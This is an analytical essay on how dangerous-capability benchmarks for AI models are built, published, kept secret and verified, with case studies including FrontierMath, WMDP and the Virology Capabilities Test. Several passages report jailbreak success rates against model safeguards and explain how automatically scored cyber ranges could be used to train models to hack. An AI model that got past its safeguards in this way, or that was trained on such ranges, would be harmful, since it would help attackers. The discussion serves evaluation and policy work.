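One approach is to give every question a date. LiveCodeBench draws on programming contests, and a tester can score each model only on problems that appeared after its training data ends. This prevents ordinary contamination without secrecy, as long as developers correctly report when the training data ends. But it leaves few questions for the newest models. Suppose a benchmark gains 50 questions a month, and one model's training data ended six months ago while another's ended one month ago. The first model has 300 new questions, but only 50 are new to both. If both models score around 80% on those 50, the standard error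 of the difference is eight points, so one model would have to lead by about 16 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

Testers can also combine renewal with secrecy. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes ArxivRollBench, a series of private tests, each built from six months of newly posted research papers in eight fields. The method is inspired by the one-time pad, a cipher whose key is safe only if nobody uses it twice. New papers keep arriving, so the material should not run out. But the question formats stay the same, so a developer could train a model on thousands of similar questions made from older papers.

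Generating variants is even cheaper. Cheng and colleagues' programs for turning GSM8K problems into new ones cost less than eight cents per original problem. But changing the names and numbers in an easy problem usually produces another easy problem, so variants make scores meaningful again but don't give models more room to improve.

#### Fresh questions also need to be hard

LiveBench's first- and fifth-ranked models were only 1.09 points apart in Akhtar and colleagues' data, even though the benchmark is updated regularly. The updates may have made those scores more trustworthy, but they did not separate the top models. The gap on LiveCodeBench was 3.9 points. Refreshing benchmarks, as Akhtar and colleagues recommend, is a reasonable defense against contamination, but their own examples give little reason to expect it to prevent saturation unless the new questions are also harder or more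 numerous.

Irregular has tried to make harder tests by using real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. In its FrontierCyber suite, a model may have to discover a flaw that nobody knew about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor:

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
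| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite challenges leave plenty of room for stronger models, but they may not last. GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels are evidently an unreliable guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. A single advance could make several levels easy at once.

Another idea is to remove the ceiling on scores. *The Metanym Game* (2026) presents a benchmark with no answer key, designed so that the scores models can reach keep rising as models improve. Its ratings of 12 models had a correlation of 0.98 with their GPQA-Diamond scores, and 0.94 among the top eight. This is good evidence that the game measures something similar to GPQA-Diamond, but weaker evidence that it will last longer. That depends on whether it can separate future models that all get nearly every GPQA-Diamond question right.

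### What harder tests cost

Writing new mathematics problems can be slow, but building a new cyber range is a major engineering project. Ghanem explained that a realistic range needs several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, and working security software. The people who can build one are usually busy defending real networks. Software can assemble a range from known weaknesses, but the result tends to lack the connections of a real network, where a document on one machine might reveal how to attack another.

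Models also improve while the builders work. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of

2^(5 / 4.7) ≈ 2.1

during the five months that Zero Energy took to build. A range twice as hard as the best model could manage at the start would be within reach by the time it was ready. To last another 12 months, it would have to begin about 12 times as hard. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the February trend by a wide margin, so even those figures may be too low.

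But if a range is much too hard for every current model, they will all score zero, and testers will learn little from it until models catch up. Counting completed steps helps because testers can see models getting closer to a full attack before any of them manages one. In April, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 could not finish The Last Ones but completed an average of 16 of its 32 steps, while Mythos Preview averaged 22.

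### Keeping scores comparable

Replacing questions also makes it harder to measure progress. Suppose last year's best model scored 80% on the old test and this year's best model scores 70% on the new one. The new model could be worse, or the new test could be harder. To find out, the tester has to run the old model on the new test. If the old model scores 50%, the new model is better.

AISI deals with this problem by keeping some tasks unchanged. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 of the 96 tasks in AISI's suite, because AISI has older results for those 70. Only eight of the 70 are expert-level, so they are less useful for comparing the strongest models, which differ mainly on the hardest tasks. To check whether using this subset affected the comparison, AISI also ran the full suite with a limit of 50 million tokens, 20 times the usual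 limit. Each open model still matched the same closed models.

Testers need access to old models for such checks, but developers often withdraw closed ones. An open-weight model is a better reference because anyone can keep a copy. It will only work for a few generations of tests, though, because once the tests are so hard that the old model scores zero, its scores no longer show how much harder each new test is.

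### Other uses for a saturated test

A test that every leading model passes can still measure how cheaply and reliably each one passes. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run they finished, so they had the same success rate on those runs. But GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. That difference is large for network defenders, because an attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra.

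Measuring reliability can also reveal differences that are hard to see in average scores. If one model solves each task 95% of the time and another 99%, the first has a 77% chance of solving the same task five times in a row, while the second has a 95% chance.

CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results from a paper's code, remained useful after agents had nearly reached its ceiling. Researchers fixed its faults and used it to compare agents' costs and consistency, and to separate the effect of the model from that of its scaffold. They also ran a small randomized experiment on real papers and found that people worked about twice as fast with an agent's help. The true gain was probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without an agent ran out of time.

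These measurements would help a developer better understand a dangerous model, but a saturated test still couldn't show that a model is safe.

### Publishing a random answer key

Ishida and colleagues suggested in 2025 that testers could publish a benchmark in full and still notice if a model had trained on it. Each question has two correct answers, and the tester picks one at random for the answer key. A question might ask for 12 × 7 plus either 1 or 2, so both 85 and 86 are correct. A model that solves every problem but has never seen the key will match it only half the time, on average. A score well above 50% therefore suggests that the model has learned the key.

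On a test with 400 questions, the standard error of a 50% score is 2.5 points, so a score above 55% would be hard to explain by luck. How much leakage it takes to get there depends on the model's ability. If a model has memorized a share f of the key and can solve a share a of the remaining questions, its expected score is

f + (1 − f) × a / 2

A model that can solve 95% of the questions would reach 55% after memorizing about 14% of the key. A model that can solve only 60% would have to memorize about 36% to reach the same score. A weak model could therefore gain a lot from leaked answers without the tester noticing. The method would also miss a developer that worked out the correct answers and trained on those instead of the published key.

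The random key makes it harder to compare honest models too. Two models that can solve 90% and 80% of the questions would score about 45% and 40%, which halves the gap, and the random choice adds noise. The tester would need nearly eight times as many questions to separate them as reliably as an ordinary test would. The benchmark would also still saturate once the best models could solve every question, with scores near 50% instead of 100%.

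The method works best for questions with short answers. It would be hard to apply to a cyber range, where a model succeeds by taking control of a network, so there is no answer key to randomize.

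## Whether published tests help people do harm

Publishing a dangerous-capability test could help someone do harm in three ways. The questions and answers could teach a harmful method. The choice of tasks could show an attacker which steps matter most. And if a program scores the tasks, someone could use them to train a more dangerous model.

How serious each of these is depends on what people can already get elsewhere. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, proposes judging an AI model by the risk it adds "compared with the tools an actor already possesses". The same standard works for a published test. A dull note on why a procedure keeps failing might save an attacker months, while an alarming question adds almost no risk if the answer is in any microbiology textbook.

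### What the questions and answers teach

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) published 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which had cost more than $200,000 to develop. It argued that private tests were holding back research on misuse, and that developers' own tests covered so few ways of doing harm that a low score on them gave little reassurance.

To make publication safe, the team avoided the most dangerous knowledge and asked about closely related topics or small parts of it. Experts flagged questions that seemed sensitive, and the team dropped them. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped the team comply with US export controls. The process removed 122 biology questions.

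The remaining questions probably teach an attacker very little. For one of the more sensitive groups of biology topics, Li and colleagues judged that an unskilled person could already find most of the knowledge through routine online searches. A multiple-choice question also gives only a single fact, without the steps needed to use it.

The Virology Capabilities Test contains more valuable knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the Center for AI Safety published a report on it in April 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) describes 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, developed with 57 virologists. The question writers tried to make the answers hard to find on the web and apparently succeeded, since virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs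 are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists.

SecureBio has also run the test on a model before its release and publishes its scores for models from nine companies on a public dashboard. The scores show which models know the most virology but don't teach anyone virology, whereas a complete answer key could. In 2025, o3 missed about 181 of the 322 questions, so the key would have given an attacker many answers that neither a leading model nor most specialists could supply.

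The answer key becomes less valuable as models improve, because an attacker can ask a model instead. It would still help an attacker that experts have checked the key and that using it doesn't require getting past a model's safeguards. Those safeguards seem to be a modest obstacle, though. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks done on a computer, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting models to provide information that could also be used for harm. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as a control group, and models working alone often did even better. Publishing easy questions therefore adds less danger than it used to, but only because models now provide the same help.

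### What the choice of tasks gives away

A test's list of topics can help an attacker even without any answers. If the test's makers have worked out which steps of an attack are hardest and written questions about them, the list shows readers where to concentrate. Specialists call this an attention hazard. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, cites attention hazards as one reason to divide the findings of safety tests into those for the public, those for trusted experts, and those that should stay private.

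Li and colleagues considered this danger when they chose WMDP's topics. They wrote that a public benchmark could not list every sensitive area of biology, so they picked areas that seemed unlikely to add much risk if disclosed. They describe how an attack might proceed only in broad stages, such as design and testing, which would be of little use to anyone planning one.

More specific findings are harder to publish safely. CSIS wants evaluators to identify which bottleneck a model removes or weakens and how that changes the speed of an attack or the expertise it requires. A developer needs those details to choose safeguards, but an attacker could use the same report to learn which problems no longer require an expert. Evaluators could, for example, tell the public that the model gives serious help with two of the five stages of an attack, and tell only the developer which two.

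A topic list would probably be most useful to someone with a scientific education but no experience in the field. A state weapons program employs people who already know the bottlenecks, and a complete amateur could do little with a topic heading.

### Other reasons for holding material back

Some testers keep hazardous questions private mainly to protect the test. Scale AI announced DualChem on October 28, 2026, as the first benchmark from its research agreement with the US government's AI testing center. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could support either legitimate research or harm. More than 30 models averaged about 50%, and the best scored about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model's help and 48% with it.

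In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, says the company held out the data so that people could trust the results, because models overfit to widely distributed tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety-test results, gives the same reason for keeping its questions private. Both explanations concern the reliability of results rather than misuse, which would be an obvious reason to hide such questions.

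How long a test should stay secret depends on why it is secret. If contamination were the only concern, Scale AI could publish DualChem's questions as soon as it had replaced them. But it should keep any dangerous answers private even after it retires the test.

A tester can also release most of its work and restrict the rest. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological hazards. The researchers openly released their framework and the models' scores on individual questions, but put the hazardous prompts and replies under controlled access. Others can search those scores for signs of likely errors with the statistical method from *Fantastic Bugs*, although they would need access to the question to confirm an error.

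MLCommons, an industry consortium, cites misuse, contamination and statistical uncertainty as reasons for withholding parts of its jailbreak benchmark. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model past its safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, from defamation to weapons capable of mass harm. The models received each request as written and then rewritten as a jailbreak. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%.

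They published each model's overall grade and the average result in each category across all models. They withheld the jailbreaks and each model's results by category. In deciding what to release, they considered the worst realistic harm, including how severe and reversible it would be, whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers lacked mainly information or mainly materials.

These criteria led to different plans for the two most sensitive categories. For weapons, Maple and colleagues expect to keep publishing only averages across models. For child sexual exploitation, they expect to start publishing each model's results, because child-safety experts advised that this would help organizations that respond to abuse.

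For now, they withhold the model-by-model results in every category because they can't give reliable margins of error. The AI graders make more mistakes than MLCommons considers acceptable, and each category has only 24 original requests. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 20% of the jailbreaks in a category, and all the versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together. The standard error is then about

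√(0.2 × 0.8 / 24) ≈ 0.08

or 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 36%, even before counting the graders' mistakes. This is a good reason to withhold the figures on defamation too, where the danger of misuse is much smaller. More requests and better graders would remove it.

Gray Swan, by contrast, publishes each model's results on chemical and biological misuse. Its testers had a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards on a single attempt, compared with 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker could use these figures to choose a model, but 100 attempts would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and more than a 99% chance against the second, if the attempts were independent and nobody blocked the attacker's account. The developers of closed models can also respond to a poor result by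 strengthening the safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies already downloaded, which makes MLCommons' caution more understandable.

### Why hacking tests are different

Publishing test questions and answers is usually less dangerous in cybersecurity than in biology or chemistry. Capture-the-flag competitions already teach people to attack computers, and developers can patch a software flaw, while a method for making a pathogen keeps working. When experts reviewed WMDP, most of their concerns were about biology and chemistry, so Li and colleagues did not give the cybersecurity questions the extra round of checks.

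Automatic scoring also makes a hacking test more dangerous because a developer can use the test to train a model to hack. The developer has the model attempt each attack on a cyber range many times. The range's scoring program checks which attempts worked, so no person has to judge them, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the actions that led to success.

Biology and chemistry tests are much less useful for this kind of training. A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but a model trained on the marks may learn little beyond those answers. To find out whether a laboratory procedure works, someone usually has to carry it out, which is far slower than running a program.

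A model learns most from exercises it solves only some of the time. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 exercises with 16 attempts at each. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts produces 1,600 successful attacks to learn from, while one that succeeds on 0.1% produces only 16. A model that always succeeds has almost nothing to learn from them. The ranges that best separate the leading models would therefore also be among the most useful for training them. Once those models have saturated a range, it could still help train weaker ones, including open-weight models that criminals can retrain.

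Dividing an attack into stages could make training easier. *CyberDualEval* (2026) turns each of 430 vulnerabilities into three tasks, from analyzing the flaw to writing a working exploit, and provides automatic checks for some of them. A model that always fails at the last stage could start by practicing the earlier ones. The benchmark scores each model's reply by how much it reduces the work remaining before someone could carry out an attack. Testers could score their own exercises the same way to help judge which are safe to publish.

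There is some evidence that developers train models on public, automatically scored tasks, such as those in SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. But those are mostly ordinary computing tasks, and the models trained for SWE-bench did badly on CyberGym. To measure the danger directly, researchers could train one of two identical open-weight models on a published range, then test both on networks that neither had seen. Criminals who trained a model this way would have little reason to announce it, so a lack of public reports would be weak evidence that none had done so.

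The danger also depends on how many similar exercises are already available. CyberGym is a large public set of real software flaws with a scoring program, so another set of the same kind would probably add little. A realistic network such as AISI's Zero Energy would be harder to replace. Defenders could also use models that are better at attacking to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on feedback from more than 100 conference participants, distinguishes between testing for dangerous abilities and drawing out more of them. It suggests that companies and countries may benefit from warning each other about a dangerous model, but that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. A range with automatic scoring can be used for both. One solution is for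 the tester to publish the results and a general description, but run the range itself and limit the number of attempts. Twenty attempts would be enough to roughly check a published score but far too few to train a model.

### Whether easier questions are safe to publish

Supporters of publication argue that proxy questions, like those in WMDP, are safe to publish because they test something easier than helping to build a weapon. A model that lacks the basic knowledge probably can't help much, while one that has it may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Researchers could be reassured by a low score without having given attackers anything important.

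Li and colleagues tested whether the public biology questions were a good substitute for the 122 they had removed. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, each scored about the same on both sets. That is encouraging, but the private set was small. A score of 65% on 122 questions has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so chance could hide a real gap of eight points. The comparison also can't show whether either set predicts what someone could do in a laboratory.

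A bigger problem is that easy questions become less useful as models improve. The table compares scores reported in 2025 for models and human experts on four biology tests.

| Test | Experts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 60% | about 87% (o1) |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 79% | 78% (o3) |
| BioLP-bench (harder protocol problems) | 38% | 34% (o4-mini) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | 43.8% (o3) |

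Once a model scores 87% on WMDP, the test can't provide the reassurance that justified publishing it, but researchers can still use it to study weaker models.

High scores also do not show that a model is dangerous in practice. In a 2025 study by Active Site, novices with access to models had no clear advantage in laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, so the study may understate how much newer models can help novices.

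Testers now need harder questions to measure further progress. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer provided useful information about models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. The proxy argument is therefore weakest for the questions testers most need, because the answers may also help an attacker.

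A test question can be difficult without being hazardous. Test makers could ask about a difficult laboratory problem with a harmless organism and check the scores against a small private set of hazardous questions, as Li and colleagues did. Publishing even a few harmless examples from a private test can be useful. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that benchmarks are the only biological-risk tests whose reported results outsiders can clearly interpret, because their makers usually provide sample questions.

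## Whether outsiders can trust results from tests they cannot see

People who can't see a test have to trust its owner, and they may not know who else has seen it. The FrontierMath benchmark launched in November 2024, but the public did not learn that OpenAI had supported it until about six weeks later. OpenAI's access to most of the problems and solutions became widely known only in January 2025.

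### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems. The mathematicians who wrote them signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss the problems by email or put them in online editors. Many believed that no AI company would see their work.

OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned them and could see the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set that was not yet finished. The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly naming the company. Epoch AI asked before the benchmark's November launch but did not get permission until shortly before December 20, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and a record score on the benchmark.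 A new version of the FrontierMath paper then acknowledged OpenAI's support but did not mention its access to the problems.

That access became widely known in January 2025 through a LessWrong forum post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about OpenAI's involvement. The contract had allowed Epoch to say that an AI company was paying, but not which one, and Epoch had told only some contributors even that. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

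Outsiders cannot check that promise. One commenter on the post pointed out that even if OpenAI kept it, the company could still use its copy to target the benchmark by testing many small experimental models on the problems. Its rivals could not do the same, because OpenAI's access was exclusive.

The held-out set was supposed to provide an independent check. Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that the set already existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote around the same time that the team was still developing it. The mathematician believed OpenAI's reported score for o3 but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

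By 2026, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers but only 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, the hardest, it had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI kept the other 20 entirely to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the two groups:

| Part of FrontierMath | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Held-out problems |
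|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. But the held-out sets are too small for this to be very reassuring. In Tiers 1–3, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 237 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 53) ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 percentage points. The ten-point gap is therefore compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage on the problems OpenAI had to an advantage of about 25 points.

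The Tier 4 results look better for OpenAI, since its model did worse on the problems the company had access to. GPT-5.2 Pro had shown the same pattern, solving 5 of those 28 problems and 10 of the 20 held-out ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* calls this "no evidence of over-fitting". That is fair, but the held-out problems may just be easier, in which case access to the other 28 could have raised the model's score on them and still left it below its score on the held-out ones.

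A rival developer's model would make a good control, because the rival has seen neither group of problems. If it scored 10% on the 28 problems and 55% on the held-out 20, GPT-5.4 Pro's 25% on the 28 would look suspicious. If it also scored 25% and 55%, there would be no sign that access had helped GPT-5.4 Pro.

Epoch AI has since made more open arrangements. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, xAI paid for a test of Grok 4, and Epoch AI disclosed the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and published the results. For its newer benchmark of unsolved problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch AI charges for access to the programs that check solutions but promises not to give any company exclusive access.

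### When the tester's customers are also being tested

A tester can also favor a paying customer without showing it any test questions. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that Scale AI ranks models from OpenAI and Cohere, which it lists as customers. They argue that a company in this position has a financial reason to choose questions that suit its clients. It could also favor them by accident if the same people write a client's training data and grade the test, because a model trained on their answers will tend to write the way they like.

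Bansal and Maini simulated this second kind of bias. GPT-4o stood in for the staff of one data company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the staff of another, and each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then gave both copies 805 new requests. GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy's response to each request was better.

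| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

The two judges read the same responses, so a difference of nearly 12 points is hard to explain by chance. When Bansal and Maini converted the votes into Elo ratings, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers was 7 Elo points ahead under one judge and 81 behind under the other. The experiment can't show how biased each judge was, because nobody knows which copy was better.

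The bias is probably weaker among human graders than among language models. Language models tend to recognize their own writing and rate it higher, while a data company employs many graders with different tastes. Bansal and Maini also say they do not see the bias in Scale AI's current rankings. It matters most where graders judge the quality of an answer. A script that checks whether a model has taken over a network is not affected by style, although the tester could still choose networks that suit a client's model.

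A developer that pays for a dangerous-capability test would often prefer a low score. The tester could produce one by allowing too few attempts or choosing tasks the model is known to be bad at. Bansal and Maini propose that testers publish a statement of their financial interests, and that the organizations that test models be separate from those that help train them. They compare the problem to finance, where firms must keep divisions with conflicting interests apart. Readers could use the statement to decide which results to treat with more suspicion, but not to work out how large any bias was.

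### What a reader needs besides the score

Even an independent tester has to explain what a score means. The STREAM standard, from McCaslin and colleagues, lists 28 things that a report should disclose about a test of a model's chemical or biological capabilities. They cover the threat being tested, how the test was built and graded, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, a comparison with human performance, and the developer's interpretation. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a developer could score well by honestly describing a bad test.

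*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of its examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio used its recommended version, which requires the model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

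Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the published scores of human experts and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The virology comparison was unequal because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

None of the three reports included an example question. This was a particular problem for Anthropic's private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, because readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or just recall. Publishing a single example would have caused little contamination. The reports also did not say what results would have changed the developer's conclusions.

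McCaslin and colleagues would let developers withhold hazardous details. A developer can black out the dangerous parts of an example question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. It also gets credit for a withheld detail if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust the independent body, but they no longer rely on the developer alone.

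#### Claude Mythos 5.1 as an example

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model was unlikely to cross its CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It already assumed that the model could help people make known ones. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, examined the evidence in the system card. The table compares that evidence with some of STREAM's main items.

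| STREAM item | What Anthropic disclosed | What readers still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | Whether the model could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need | Little |
| The experts | Three people gave feedback on help with chemical weapons | Whether other experts would agree |
| The model's resources | On an RNA design task, two hours of tool use, a GPU and one million tokens | How much better it would do with more |
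| The human comparison | People had two to three hours for the same task | Whether the comparison was fair |
| The conclusion | The model was unlikely to cross the threshold | Whether an outside body would reach the same conclusion from the unpublished evidence |

The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought it depended too heavily on a few experts. The concern is reasonable. If one in five qualified experts would see a serious danger in the model, the chance that three chosen at random would all miss it is 0.8³, or about 51%. With ten experts, it falls to about 11%.

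They also suspected that the RNA task understated the model's ability, and estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. The prices they quote suggest an even larger gap, since a million tokens cost $50 and two to three hours of a specialist's time would cost $300 to $750. Anthropic deserves credit by STREAM's standards for disclosing the limits, because otherwise nobody outside the company could have objected to them.

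The most important gap is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to study other risks, such as its ability to act on its own. Readers therefore had to trust how Anthropic weighed largely subjective evidence.

### Other ways to check a hidden test

#### Publishing a fingerprint in advance

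A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file. A tester could publish the string for its question file before testing any models and release the questions years later. Anyone could then recompute the string and confirm that the tester had not changed the questions after seeing the scores.

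The tester can also fingerprint each question separately, adding random characters so that outsiders can't confirm a guess at its wording. Outsiders can then check a sample without seeing the whole test. If 10% of 500 questions are faulty and a public lottery picks 30 for release, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty question is about 96%. The tester cannot quietly replace the faulty questions, because the replacements would not match the fingerprints.

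A fingerprint proves only that the questions have not changed. It doesn't show that they are good, that nobody else had a copy, or that the published score came from the named model. A fingerprint of FrontierMath, for example, would not have revealed OpenAI's access to it. Fingerprinting is routine in computer security, but testers of dangerous capabilities do not seem to use it regularly.

#### Hiding the model and the test from each other

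Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict between a model's owner and an evaluator in terms of sets. Let P be the information that each side wants to keep private and R the information that it needs from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when

P(owner) ∩ R(evaluator) ≠ ∅ and P(evaluator) ∩ R(owner) ≠ ∅

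so that each side needs something that the other wants to hide. An evaluator may want a version of the model without safeguards, which the owner is reluctant to share. The owner may want to read the evaluator's prompts to make sure that nobody is stealing the model, but the prompts contain the secret test.

Current arrangements mostly protect the model's owner, so evaluators sometimes hold back their best tests. The makers of ARC-AGI tested o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles because they did not want to send their fully hidden set to OpenAI's servers. Evaluators also need to know that the model they test is the one customers will get. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an arbitrary ID number, which would reveal nothing about how the developer built it.

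Two technical methods could help verify results while protecting both the developer and the tester. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read, could run the model on the questions and release only the score. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that a particular model produced a result without revealing the model. Either method could show that the stated test ran on the stated model, but outsiders would still have to trust the hardware or software and the quality of the questions.

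These methods are not yet ready for routine use on the largest models. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that the methods probably need to become more efficient and easier to operate first. Enclaves, for instance, require all parties to be online at once. NIST's agreement with OpenMined is for research on such methods.

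A simpler solution for open-weight models is to run them on servers the developer does not control. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on servers owned by another company, Fireworks, so that DeepSeek would not receive the FrontierMath problems. The servers returned so many errors that Epoch AI used a random 100 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, which made the standard error about 1.7 times as large. Epoch AI also had to trust Fireworks with the questions.

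#### Giving a second evaluator the full test

A second evaluator can rerun the test, read the questions and check the scoring for errors. If it gets a similar result, the public has good evidence that the first tester did not invent the score or make an obvious mistake. The public must still trust that the second evaluator is competent and independent, and that it had enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

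Evaluators can earn outsiders' trust more easily by describing the limits of their work. SecureBio asks developers for versions of their models without safety filters or safety training, and discloses which versions it received. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card would go further and let an outside assessor read all the unpublished evidence, question the developer and publish its own conclusions. They cite SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as an example.

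Contracts can prevent outsiders from checking a test. Epoch AI can test any model on the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI commissioned and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. A second evaluator could therefore check the benchmark only with the agreement of OpenAI, whose own models are tested on it.

#### Releasing retired and sample questions

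Outsiders can read old questions to judge how carefully a tester worked, although the current questions may be better or worse. Testers can also release a small sample while the rest of the test is still in use, as Epoch AI did with 12 FrontierMath problems.

That sample could have given an early warning about FrontierMath's errors. Epoch AI said in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and cautiously assumed a rate of 10%. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of them after a review in 2026. If 42% of the problems were faulty, the chance that ten picked at random would all be sound is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%.

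Ten problems from the first three tiers had been public since early 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected one of them after several models correctly answered the misstated version. One error in ten is consistent with the error rate Epoch AI had assumed. Either the public problems were better than the rest or nobody had checked them thoroughly enough. Choosing which problems to publish by lottery would address the first possibility, but the second requires more thorough checking.

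None of this works for permanently hazardous answers, for which a second evaluator is the better check.

### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. Developers can choose to follow the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

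| Rules | What the public must receive | What developers may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part | Details that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or whose release would break the law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same | Broadly the same |
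| The EU code of practice | A summary of the developer's report on the model, where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Sensitive commercial information, and anything that would weaken safeguards or security |

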